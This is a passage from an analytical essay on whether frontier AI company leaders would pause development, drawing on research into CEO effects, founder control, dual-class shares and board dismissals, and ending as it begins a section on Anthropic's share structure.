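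They also concede that mavericks acting alone seem to have done a lot of good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case against them mainly on that concession. They reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case a push towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance. That reply seems to me to offer little reassurance about frontier AI, where money and rivalry already push companies to continue.

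### What the model leaves out

Pausing has a payoff of 0 only if nobody else goes ahead. Suppose a rival will continue with probability *r* and run the same risk of the same disaster. The threshold then rises to 1/(1 + (1 − *r*)*L*). At *r* = 0.75 it is about 31%, the same as for a leader who weighs losses at a quarter of their size. An outside observer therefore can't tell from the decision alone whether a leader gives less weight to disaster or expects a rival to continue anyway.

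If the rival is certain to continue, the leader never pauses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a more elaborate model, where the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect each company's decision because everybody suffers it whoever causes it. It adds that the more leaders fear disaster, the more reason they have to race if they think their safeguards are better than a rival's. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* finds conditions in which both sides would rationally pause, because the possible loss outweighs what either could expect to win.

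The bet also happens only once, whereas companies train one model after another. A person who catches 60% of real dangers has about an 8% chance of catching five in a row, compared with 72% for three people who each have a veto. But the three would also stop nearly half of the harmless models, and after a few false alarms the company might well abolish the vetoes.

Most real pauses are partial. Suppose a six-week delay reduces the gain by a tenth and halves the probability of disaster. With *L* = 9, a risk-neutral leader should prefer the delay to continuing at once if he puts the probability of disaster without a delay above about 2%, and should prefer stopping altogether only if he puts it above about 18%. The leader who puts it at 5% would refuse to stop but would accept the delay. A short delay is therefore weak evidence that a leader is unusually worried.

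The model's most serious omission is that a leader may control what his colleagues see. If a leader never votes to pause and hides the evidence in half of the dangerous cases, two colleagues with vetoes catch 42% of real dangers, compared with 84% if they saw everything. One honest person deciding alone would catch more than 42%.

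## Statistical studies of how much chief executives matter

Upper echelons theory predicts that different leaders would make different choices in the same circumstances. If so, the financial accounts of ordinary companies that have changed chief executives should show it. Researchers have looked for this evidence since 1972. Most measure the CEO effect, the share of the variation in company results that a statistical study attributes to who the chief executive is.

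### Dividing up the differences in profit

The usual method starts with return on assets, a company's annual profit divided by the value of what it owns. Researchers subtract the general rise or fall across companies that year, then whatever is typical of the industry, then the company's own long-run average. They then check whether what remains is consistently high or low under the same chief executive. Suppose a company that averages 6% over twelve years earns about 8% in each of one chief executive's six years and about 4% in each of her successor's. Researchers would attribute the two-point differences from the average to the two chief executives and treat the smaller yearly variation as unexplained.

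Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, applied this method to 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. The share of differences in return on assets attributed to the chief executive rose from 7.8% in the first twenty years to 10.8% in the next twenty and 15.7% in the last. Industry came to matter far less over the same period. Part of the rise may be a statistical artefact, because the unexplained share of the differences doubled, and noisier profits make chance patterns easier to find. But the CEO effect also rose under a second method less prone to this problem, from 13.8% to 22.9%.

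Researchers have long disputed how much of the measured CEO effect is luck. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) describes a test that Fitza published in 2014. He kept the real list of companies, industries and chief executives but replaced the profits with random numbers, so the true CEO effect was zero. The method still estimated a CEO effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade publication, reported this as a finding that over 70% of the CEO effect could be due to chance.

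Quigley and Graffin (2017) repeated the test in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* and got similar numbers, but argued that Fitza had misread the numbers.

| Estimate of the CEO effect | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's 2014 study | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted for the number of chief executives | 13.0% | 0.0% |
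| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The 11.0% can be predicted from the size of the sample, which had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, observed over 20,348 company-years. Every chief executive after a company's first adds an average to fit, and each extra average captures a little random variation. Noise alone should therefore produce an effect of about (3,627 − 1,399)/(20,348 − 1), which is 11.0%. The standard adjustment removes exactly this amount. The multilevel model avoids the problem by estimating how widely chief executives vary as a group instead of fitting a separate average for each.

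Fitza replied that the CEO effect almost disappears under more realistic assumptions about chance, whichever method one uses. His first random numbers were independent from year to year, but real luck can last. If a rival's factory burns down and takes four years to rebuild, whoever is chief executive during those years will look talented, and no adjustment for the number of chief executives can correct that.

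The random-number test shows that the older estimates were too high, and Quigley and Graffin show that subtracting 13.3 from 17.7 is the wrong correction. Neither side can tell from profit figures alone how long luck lasts, so the plausible range for the chief-executive effect is wide, from around 4% to above 20%. Quigley (2021) concluded that the evidence increasingly favours a large effect, though he is a party to the dispute.

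### Managers who change companies

Managers control investment, borrowing and takeovers more directly than profit. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) examined these choices by following slightly more than 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies, about 600 companies in all, between 1969 and 1999. If a manager borrows more heavily than is normal for one company and then does the same at another, that looks like a personal style.

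"Managing with Style" (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) first modelled each company policy using the company's fixed characteristics, the year and its current finances, then added the managers' identities. On average, this raised the share of variation the model explained by more than four percentage points. For the number of takeovers, the share rose 11 points, from 25% to 36%. For spending on overheads it rose 37 points, nearly all of it from chief executives. For the level of debt, chief executives added nothing measurable.

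Chief executives were often not the managers who mattered most. They accounted for three of the 11 points for takeovers, and most of the rest came from division heads and chief operating officers. For research spending, perhaps the closest item on the list to training an AI model, chief executives added one point, and finance chiefs and other executives added four. This fits Hambrick and Mason's expectation that the whole top team would predict a company's choices better than its chief executive alone.

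Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have shown that managers cause these differences. If boards hire managers for strategies the boards already favour, the same policies will appear at each company a manager joins, even though he did not cause them.

Their design also leaves out anybody who has run only one company. When one person has always been in charge, as Zuckerberg has at Meta, the method cannot separate that person's effect from the company's. Fitza's sample and that of Quigley and Graffin likewise excluded companies with a single chief executive throughout. So the leaders most likely to be dominant, founders who never left, are largely missing from the best-known estimates.

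Later work has cast doubt on the idea that chief executives carry a management style from one company to the next. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, focused on exogenous departures, meaning those unrelated to the company's performance or plans, such as a death. If chief executives impose their own styles, company policy should shift unusually far in one direction or the other after such a departure, but it did not. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style*, drew on 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and found no abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability.

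After other departures, including dismissals, Fee and colleagues did find unusually large policy changes. The changes were larger where the company had more replacement candidates. The researchers concluded that chief executives can cause changes that the board anticipated when it hired them. For pause decisions, this suggests that replacing a leader could change a company's conduct a great deal if those choosing the successor want it to change, and much less if they don't.

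In *Revisiting Managerial "Style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's study and mostly got weaker results. They then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked and ran the same analysis again. The invented careers produced "styles" about as strong as the real ones. Fitza ran the same kind of test, but I find this one more damaging because the claim that managers carry habits from one employer to the next depends on the careers being real.

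Studies in the same tradition continue to find large manager effects. *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance* attributes a high proportion of what its models explain to unobserved traits of managers. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) tracks managers across companies and reports that they affect how strongly a company's shares move with the market. These studies also rely on statistically identifying the effects of individual managers, so they need to pass the random-career test before they can be treated as strong evidence.

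### Deaths and hospital stays

A sudden death comes close to the replacement test because, at first, only the leader changes, while the company, its staff and its rivals stay the same. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth identified 449 deaths of serving chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden, for example from car accidents.

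In the four days around the news of a sudden death, the company's shares lost about 1% on average relative to what the market would predict, too little to distinguish from zero. But the reactions varied widely. In a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Investors thought some of these people were hard to replace and expected the company to do better without others.

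Investors could be wrong about how much leaders matter, so Jenter and colleagues checked how companies fared after losing a chief executive. In the third of companies with the worst share price reactions, the failure rate over three years was 8.5 percentage points higher than at similar companies that had not lost a chief executive. In the third with the best reactions, it was 5.7 points lower. Profitability did not change on average, but it changed by unusually large amounts in both directions.

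Fee and colleagues had also found no average change, and they found no unusual spread in company policies either. One reason they found no spread is probably that some of their 109 deaths followed long illnesses, which give a company months to prepare. Jenter and colleagues also found no unusual spread in profitability after such deaths.

Some of the patterns are relevant to young AI companies. After a leader's sudden death, shares fell by 4.0% on average at companies that had listed within the previous six years, and rose by 0.7% at companies that had been listed for longer. They fell by 6.7% in the smallest third of companies. However, all the recorded facts about the companies and the people together explained only a small part of the variation, so a company's age and its leader's age are a poor guide to how its shares would react to the leader's death.

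A hospital stay temporarily removes a chief executive without replacing them. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the medical records of chief executives at 12,753 Danish companies with the companies' accounts for 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 5.8% of its usual level, and investment also fell. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers were hospitalized.

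A company's troubles might put its chief executive in hospital, rather than the reverse. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and then only the deadliest diseases, for which patients would not delay treatment until work was quiet. The results held in both cases. The effects were significant in fast-growing companies and those with highly educated staff, and large in family firms and companies without a board, where power is concentrated.

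The study shows that a chief executive's work has some value, but not that a different healthy person would have done it differently, which is the question in the replacement test. An earlier version from 2010 comes a little closer because it covers deaths. Performance declined after the deaths of chief executives but not after those of board members.

### Options, aeroplanes and childhood disasters

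None of this shows what leaders believe or how they feel about risk. The model of a pause decision represented these separately, as the probability *p* that a leader gives to disaster and the weight *w* that he puts on a loss. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure one or the other using evidence about executives from outside the boardroom.

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence, which is an error in *p*. Large companies pay their chief executives partly in share options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Because a chief executive's salary, reputation and much of his wealth are already tied to one company, he would usually be wise to cash in some options once they are worth a lot. Malmendier and Tate classified those who held on much too long as overconfident about their own company. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), they found that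 the odds of making a takeover were 65% higher under overconfident chief executives, and that investors reacted worse to those takeovers.

Chief executives may hold options too long for other reasons. They may have good private information, although Malmendier and Tate found that those who held on did not generally profit by waiting. They may enjoy risk, in which case the measure picks up *w* as well as *p*. Or the company may attract a certain type of person. Bertrand and Schoar pointed out that an early version of this research did not control for fixed differences between companies, so it could not separate the manager's effect from the firm's. They added that Malmendier and Tate later followed chief executives who moved between companies.

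*CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies* (Cain and McKeon, 2016) uses private pilot licences as a sign of chief executives' taste for risk. Companies run by licence holders had more volatile share prices, borrowed more and made more takeovers than other companies. But a pilot may be someone who likes checklists and trusts his own training, and a licence is also a sign of money and free time. Releasing a dangerous AI model would put strangers at risk, and there is no obvious reason why a person who accepts a risk to himself should accept one on their behalf.

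In *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) identified chief executives who had grown up in American counties hit by floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and similar disasters. Those who had lived through disasters with moderate death tolls ran their companies more aggressively than those who had lived through none, while those who had lived through the worst disasters ran theirs more cautiously.

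This proxy is useful because children do not choose to live through a hurricane, so the experience cannot be a result of the adult's character. But a county's death toll is only a rough measure of what one child saw, and boards still choose whom to appoint. The effect also runs in both directions, so it is a poor guide to how a particular leader will behave. A leader who has survived several near misses might have learned that warnings are usually exaggerated or that they are usually right, depending on how bad the misses were.

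Starting a career in a recession may also have a lasting effect on managers. Schoar and Zuo (2016), in *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?*, treat it as a formative event that the manager did not choose, and Schoar and colleagues link it to how exposed the manager's companies later are to market risk.

These are all differences between groups that overlap heavily. They make it reasonable to believe that private convictions and temperament affect large corporate bets. We cannot use them to infer whether Altman or Amodei gives more weight to losses, and checking whether either has a pilot's licence would not help.

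### Chief executives nobody can contradict

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, the 2005 version of a 2001 paper by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, also supports the prediction that powerful leaders produce more varied results. It places companies with powerful chief executives among both the best and the worst performers. One of its measures of power is whether the chief executive founded the company, which is hard to explain as a result of volatile companies choosing strong leaders, because nobody becomes a founder in response to volatile returns.

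Haleblian and Finkelstein (1993), in *Top Management Team Size, CEO Dominance, and Firm Performance*, studied 47 companies in natural gas distribution and the computer industry, the closer of the two to AI. Companies with dominant chief executives did worse in fast-changing conditions than in stable ones, while those with larger top teams did better. Neither factor was significantly related to performance in natural gas distribution, where managers had little room to choose. Dominant chief executives therefore seem to hurt performance most in industries where they have the most freedom to act.

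Tang, Crossan and Rowe found in *Dominant CEO, Deviant Strategy, and Extreme Performance* (2011) that computer companies with dominant chief executives tended to follow strategies unlike the rest of the industry's, and consequently had big wins or big losses. Powerful boards weakened this tendency. In an industry where every company is racing, the unusual strategy might be to slow down, so a dominant chief executive could be the first to pause or the last to keep racing after others have paused.

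The best source on what goes on inside a top team, which numbers like these cannot show, is an older and much smaller study. For *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (1988), Eisenhardt and Bourgeois interviewed the top managers of eight microcomputer makers to learn when executives resort to politics, such as forming private alliances, lobbying behind the scenes and controlling who gets information. They found politics mainly under autocratic chief executives. Where power was shared more evenly, managers tended to argue in the open. The more political companies also performed worse.

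A sample of eight companies proves very little statistically, and failure may make a company political rather than the reverse. The mechanism is still worrying for safety decisions. The voting model allowed for a leader who hides evidence from his colleagues, but under an autocrat the staff may hide evidence too, leaving the only decision-maker badly informed.

### From profits to pauses

A CEO effect of 15% can correspond to a large difference between leaders' decisions, though people sometimes cite it as proof that leaders hardly matter. To put the figure in terms of the replacement test, suppose that companies facing an uncertain danger pause half of the time, and that half of all leaders are cautious. If the type of leader explained 15% of the variation in who pauses, cautious leaders would pause about 69% of the time and the others about 31%. The figures would be 60% and 40% for an effect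 of 4%, and about 73% and 27% for an effect of 22%.

Even the low estimate would therefore matter. But all the estimates are far below 64%, the effect that would be needed if a pause depended almost entirely on who was chief executive, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under another.

There are reasons to think chief executives' effect on pauses at AI companies differs from their effect on profit. Profit depends on customers, prices and luck, while a chief executive can order a pause in an afternoon. Bertrand and Schoar's study found a very large effect on overheads, which, if it holds up under the random-career test, would suggest that leaders differ more in what they directly control. However, safety decisions at these companies go through committees and written policies with no equivalent for dividend decisions, which could limit the chief executive's influence.

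Chief executives probably matter more in frontier AI than in most industries. The earliest of these studies found larger CEO effects in fast-growing industries, and the Danish hospital results are consistent with that. Dessein and Santos offer a theoretical reason in *Managerial Style and Attention*. Managers in a complicated environment have to choose what to pay attention to, and they attend to what they already understand, so a small difference in expertise can lead to a very different company. A leader with a background in research and one with a background in investing might start with similar opinions on safety and end up with very different ones.

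The statistical studies of chief executives cover hundreds or thousands of companies over decades, and they measure things that every company reports every year. Pauses for safety, by contrast, are rare, often secret and sometimes ambiguous. They are also less routine than the choices in these studies. A leader who is bold with takeovers may be cautious about catastrophic risks, so data on company debt can't settle how a leader would handle those risks.

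Researchers also cannot run the same kind of study on the AI companies themselves, because there are too few. Suppose three of six companies have leaders known to be cautious, three have leaders known to be bold, and exactly three companies pause. If leaders made no difference, the three that paused would be the three cautious ones one time in twenty, so that result would be suggestive. But if one cautious company carried on and one bold one paused, the match would be worthless as evidence, because chance alone would produce a match at least as good half the time.

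## Studies of founder-run and founder-controlled companies

Founders are largely missing from the best-known studies of chief executives, but other researchers have studied them directly. A founder's power can come from being chief executive or from founder control, which means having enough votes to win shareholder ballots whatever share of the company the founder owns. Some leaders, founders or not, are also safe in their jobs because investors think nobody else could do them.

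Zuckerberg has all of these advantages. Amodei is chief executive, but his stake is small and he shares the founders' votes. Most founders who run large companies are in a position closer to Amodei's. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, Fahlenbrach (2009) found that the median founder running a large American company in the 1990s owned 6.7% of its shares, and that fewer than one in seven owned more than a quarter.

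### Founders as chief executives

Fahlenbrach compared 361 founder-run companies with nearly 2,000 others. In 123 cases a founder handed over to a non-founder, so Fahlenbrach could compare the same company before and after. Under its founder, a company spent about 1.2 percentage points more of its assets each year on research and 2.4 points more on buildings and equipment. The averages across all companies were 5.3% and 6.2%, so the differences were roughly 23% and 38% of the average. Research and equipment spending are the items in ordinary company accounts closest to training AI models and buying the computers to do it.

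An investor who put equal amounts into shares of all the founder-run companies each year from 1993 to 2002 would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark predicts, or 4.4% after allowing for differences such as industry and company age. However, these companies' share prices were more volatile, and the period included a long boom. Fahlenbrach suggested that founders may have a different attitude to risk and pursue growth in ways that help the company in good times and hurt it in bad ones.

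One weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that the founder always comes first. If companies invest less as their growth slows, successors will look more cautious than founders even if a founder would have made the same choices. Founders may also stay on because their companies are doing well. To address these problems, Fahlenbrach used two facts that predict whether a founder is still in charge but should not otherwise affect spending. These were whether the company bore a founder's name when it went public and whether it dated from before 1940, in which case the founder was presumably dead.

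With one version of this method, founders appeared to spend 15.5 percentage points more of their companies' assets on buildings and equipment, which is hard to believe when the average company spent 6.2%. Companies founded before 1940 probably invest less for reasons unrelated to their founders' deaths. The smaller before-and-after estimates are more credible, though they may still be too high.

In an early version of a paper with Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, Almeida found that founders tended to give up the chief executive's job after good performance, and that a positive link between founders and performance remained after allowing for this.

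A harder problem is that the sample contains only companies that became large. Suppose 1,000 founders take big risks and 1,000 are cautious, and 50 of the risk-takers and 20 of the cautious founders build companies large enough to study. The sample would contain five risk-takers for every two cautious founders, and taking risks would look successful because the 950 risk-takers who failed are missing. The leaders of frontier AI companies were selected in a similar way, so their boldness may reflect which companies grow this large rather than how founding a company changes a person.

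Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, studied chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors than professional chief executives did, and their profit forecasts were more often too high. They also held on to share options in a way that suggested they thought their companies were undervalued. The optimistic language may just be salesmanship, but the forecasts are better evidence of overconfidence, because a chief executive who misses his own forecast usually suffers for it.

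Overconfidence about safety would lower *p* in the pause model, but these measures all concern money. A founder who overestimates next quarter's profit may still judge a safety test accurately.

*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, which used a large survey of Chinese chief executives, also found that founders took more risks and attributed this to overconfidence. The link was weaker when the chief executive also chaired the board, although one would expect it to be stronger if unchecked power made founders more reckless.

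Founders who take more of one kind of risk don't necessarily take more of another. Nishikawa's *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (2020) found that founder-led companies in the S&P 1500 took more operational risk than other companies but less financial risk. Founders may be willing to bet on a product but reluctant to borrow, perhaps because lenders can take a company away from them.

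### Founders who won't let go

Fahlenbrach found that investors valued founder-run companies more highly than others, but Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, found the reverse in start-ups. He surveyed 6,130 young American companies between 2005 and 2012 and recorded whether the founder was still chief executive and whether the founder still controlled the board. Each form of control reduced the company's valuation by between 17.1% and 22.0%. If the two effects compound, a company whose founder kept both would be worth 31% to 39% less than one whose founder had given up both. The reduction was greatest in companies at least three years old.

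According to Wasserman, a start-up needs people and money, and those with the most to offer ask for shares and board seats in return. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology, gave investors three of the board's five seats, and the board then replaced him as chief executive. His successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have done this himself, but he made sure to keep control of his next company.

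Some founders may have kept control only because no good investor wanted to buy it. Wasserman accounted for lasting differences between companies by following those that answered the survey more than once, but a company's prospects can change between surveys. The bias could also run the other way, because the founders of the most promising start-ups can raise money without giving up control.

The two findings are compatible. By the time a company is large and listed, investors have already replaced many of the founders they doubted and kept the ones they wanted. Neither finding is much evidence about safety, because a valuation reflects what investors expect to earn. A founder who holds back a profitable product will lower the company's valuation, whether the reasons are good or bad. Wasserman has described founders as choosing between being "rich" and being "king". A founder who keeps control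 has more freedom to give up money for another goal, but might not use that freedom to pause development.

### Extra votes and how long they should last

Founders who want to be both rich and king often use dual-class shares, in which one class carries more votes than the other. Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everybody else's carry one. If he owns a fraction *s* of the company, his share of the votes is

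10*s*/(10*s* + 1 − *s*),

which passes one half when *s* is greater than 1/11. He can therefore control the company while owning a little over 9% of it, and he bears only about 9% of any loss his decisions cause shareholders.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it first lists, but argue that this advantage fades as markets change. The founder then has little reason to give up control. If keeping control costs the company $1 billion, a founder with a 9% stake loses only $90 million, so he will keep it if he values it at more than that. They propose that extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

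Goshen and Hamdani's *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) defends founder control. Founders may see value in a plan that they cannot prove to investors, and control lets them persist despite investors' doubts. On this view, founders who refuse to give way may simply disagree with their investors, without being selfish or incompetent.

Both arguments apply to pauses. Extra votes could protect a founder who stops training for a year over a danger his investors think is imaginary, but they could equally protect one who ignores shareholders' warnings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a case of the second kind. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders could never have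 won because of Zuckerberg's votes.

The disagreement is partly about how long a founder's judgement stays better than other people's. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, found that young dual-class companies were valued more highly than similar companies with one class of share and were at least as efficient. As they aged, their valuations fell and they became less profitable, innovative and productive than their counterparts. Companies choose their own share structures, so those structures may not have caused the differences, but the results agree with Wasserman's finding that founder control does more harm as a start-up gets older.

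By this evidence, most frontier AI companies are young enough to benefit from founder control, but Meta may not be. Age is a crude measure, though, because AI has changed so quickly that a founder's experience could go out of date much sooner than at a newspaper or a carmaker.

### Leaders too valuable to dismiss

Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) argue in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* that a "superstar" chief executive has power over directors that does not depend on votes, because investors believe that only this person can produce exceptional returns. Their examples include Musk at Tesla and Jamie Dimon, a hired manager who runs the bank JPMorgan. The leader has this power as long as people hold that belief, even if it is wrong.

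Even independent directors who care only about shareholders will hesitate to confront someone the shareholders think irreplaceable, so the usual advice to appoint independent directors is not enough. Hamdani and Kastiel also think that superstar founders get extra votes by bargaining for them when the company lists, so extra votes may be a result of a founder's power as well as a cause of it.

They argue that the leader's power disappears when investors lose faith in him and extends only as far as his supposed contribution. If investors think a company is worth $500 billion under its present leader and $400 billion under anybody else, they should tolerate anything he does that costs the company less than $100 billion, such as a pause that costs $30 billion. If instead the directors want a pause and he refuses, they can force one only by risking a $100 billion loss.

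The second limit covers only harm to the company. Hamdani and Kastiel point out that shareholders are likely to tolerate misconduct that hurts other people if it does not reduce the company's value by much. A disaster that mostly hurt outsiders would affect shareholders' judgment only through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A superstar's power is therefore least restricted in such cases, which are also the ones where a safety pause matters most.

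In *Tornetta v. Musk*, a Delaware judge relied on the idea of a superstar chief executive. Delaware, where many large American companies are legally based, normally lets boards decide executive pay, but its judges look much harder at a deal if the executive also controls the company. In 2018 Tesla's board offered Musk shares worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met certain targets, and shareholder Richard Tornetta sued.

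In January 2024 Judge Kathaleen McCormick ruled that Musk had controlled Tesla at least for that deal, although he owned only 21.9% of the shares. According to the law firm Goodwin (2024), his influence in the boardroom counted for more than his shareholding. McCormick cancelled the award. Tesla's shareholders then approved it again, with a majority of the shares held by investors who had no personal interest in the outcome, but she refused to change her ruling.

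The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the court ruled only on the remedy, holding that cancelling the plan was improper, and gave the plaintiff $1 in damages. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk had done anything wrong, so they did not decide that question, and it is unknown whether they would have agreed that he controlled Tesla. Delaware had changed its law in March 2025 so that somebody with less than a third of the votes rarely counts as a controller.

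The second shareholder vote may be better evidence for Hamdani and Kastiel's theory than the judgment is, because shareholders who knew that a judge had found the process unfair still voted to give Musk the money. The judge's reasoning would not easily apply to a pause decision, because McCormick was reviewing a deal in which Musk stood to gain at Tesla's expense. A chief executive who decides to release a risky model is normally not making a deal with his own company, so a court would probably defer to the board.

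### Investors who want more risk

When the founder of a young company loses power, an investor usually gains it. Ewens and Malenko (2020), in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of American start-ups. Founders typically control the board at first. After the second round of fundraising, an independent director often holds the deciding vote between founders and investors. In later rounds, control shifts to venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit. Aran and Pollman (2023), in *Ousted*, add that venture capitalists also have power beyond their votes, because they supply money in stages and can withhold the next payment.

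In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capitalists use their power to push founders towards more risk, because most of a venture fund's profit comes from a few very large successes. Suppose a start-up can choose between a safe plan that will certainly double its value and a risky one that has a 10% chance of multiplying it by 30 and otherwise leaves nothing. On average, the risky plan triples the company's value. If all 20 companies in a fund take the risky plan, the fund has an 88% chance of at least one success, but each founder has a 90% chance of losing their only company.

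The founder will therefore often prefer the safe plan. Broughman and Wansley think investors overcome this with an unspoken bargain: if the founder takes the risk, the investors will let him sell some shares early, protect his job if the company struggles, and help him recover if it fails. This would explain why investors who used to replace founders now promise not to.

In the pause model, the founder in this example has a higher *w* than his investors because he minds a loss more. Replacing him with someone the investors chose could therefore make the company less cautious. strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* reports a similar warning from Wasserman, that venture capitalists can increase the pressure to "swing for the fences".

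This is compatible with the studies that found founders to be overconfident, because a person can dread a loss and still underestimate its probability. Whether a founder is more cautious than his investors depends on which tendency is stronger and on how much he still has at stake. A founder who has already sold shares worth billions has much less to fear from the company's failure, which is the purpose of letting him sell. We can't infer how much founders or investors care about harm to outsiders from a founder's fear for his fortune or an investor's indifference to one failure.

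### How rarely boards dismiss anyone

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, found that boards of large American companies dismissed only about 2% of their chief executives each year. In his model, directors are unsure how able the chief executive is, learn from each year's profits, and dismiss him once they expect the gain from a replacement to exceed the cost of the change. The model produces so few dismissals only if directors act as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million.

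Taylor concluded that most of this is entrenchment rather than a real cost to shareholders, meaning that directors find it unpleasant or against their own interests to remove a chief executive they work with. He estimated that shareholders would be 3% better off if directors ignored this reluctance. The figures depend on his model, and some dismissals look like retirements from outside, so the 2% dismissal rate may be too low.

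At a dismissal rate of 2% a year, a chief executive has about an 18% chance of being dismissed over ten years. If the same rate applied to the seven AI leaders, we would expect one dismissal roughly every seven years. Several years without a dismissal would therefore not show that their boards were weak. Fahlenbrach notes that founders are less likely than other chief executives to be dismissed, so founder dismissals should be even rarer.

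Founders may also leave without being formally dismissed. Aran and Pollman use "ousted" for founders who resign under pressure despite having carefully protected their control. They say this happens regularly but concede that its frequency is hard to measure. The pressures they list include poor results, legal trouble, protests by staff or the public, and personal difficulties. A founder who owns a large stake may also be richer if he leaves.

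### Kalanick at Uber and Neumann at WeWork

Travis Kalanick co-founded the taxi-hailing company Uber and led its expansion into cities where its service was often illegal. His investors tolerated this while Uber grew. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber and the company's failure to act on her complaints. Other troubles followed, including a lawsuit over self-driving technology and the discovery that Uber had used software to avoid officials trying to catch its drivers. Kalanick's mother died in an accident in May, and in June he went on leave.

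A week later, five investors demanded Kalanick's resignation. The New York Times reported that they had about 40% of the votes. Kalanick had around 16%, but with two allies he had been able to count on a majority, so the investors could not be sure of winning. He resigned within hours, saying that he had accepted their request so that another fight would not distract Uber. But he stayed on the board and kept the right to fill two other seats, which he used that September without consulting the other directors. Benchmark, one of the five investors, had already sued him over those seats.

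Adam Neumann had a stronger legal position at WeWork, which rented out shared offices. He controlled a majority of the votes and could have replaced the directors, but the company was running out of money. It had lost nearly $2 billion in 2018. In August 2019 it published the documents for a stock market listing, and investors read about the losses, Neumann's extra votes and his business dealings with the company. Private investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion that January, and by September its bankers were discussing a figure below $15 billion.

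WeWork postponed the listing and so lost a $6 billion bank loan that depended on the sale. SoftBank, the Japanese company that was its largest outside investor, wanted Neumann to leave. His voting control let him dismiss the board but not force anyone to lend to WeWork. He had also borrowed heavily against his own shares, so a collapse would have ruined him too. On 24 September he resigned as chief executive and gave up his voting majority. A month later, SoftBank agreed to a rescue that included up to $1.7 billion for him.

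Kalanick gave way mainly to avoid a fight he might have won, while Neumann did so because he needed outside funding. Investors in both companies had known about some of the founder's behaviour for years, and they moved against him when it began to threaten the value of their shares. Hamdani and Kastiel cite both companies as examples of sophisticated investors failing to restrain a founder they believed in.

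An AI company's leader, with or without founder control, could face the same pressure after pausing for so long that the company needed new money and could not raise it. A leader who releases a dangerous model while sales are rising is much less likely to face it, at least until something goes wrong.

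## What charters, share classes and safety policies say about who can stop

Legal control of a company does not always decide what happens, as Neumann found at WeWork. But a director who wants to stop a model still needs to know whether they have the right to, which is usually set out in one of two places.

A company's charter creates its classes of shares and sets what each class can vote on. Its published safety framework specifies which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Changing the charter normally takes a shareholder vote, and shareholders can sue if directors ignore the charter, but a company can usually rewrite its safety framework without outside approval.

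Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware, where the board runs the company unless the charter provides otherwise. In practice, the board delegates nearly everything to the chief executive. So when a company has no written rule on who may refuse a release, the chief executive decides, and a majority of the directors can take the decision away from him.

### Anthropic's two special shares

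Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The company has five classes of share, but control depends mostly on two single shares that carry no right to profit.

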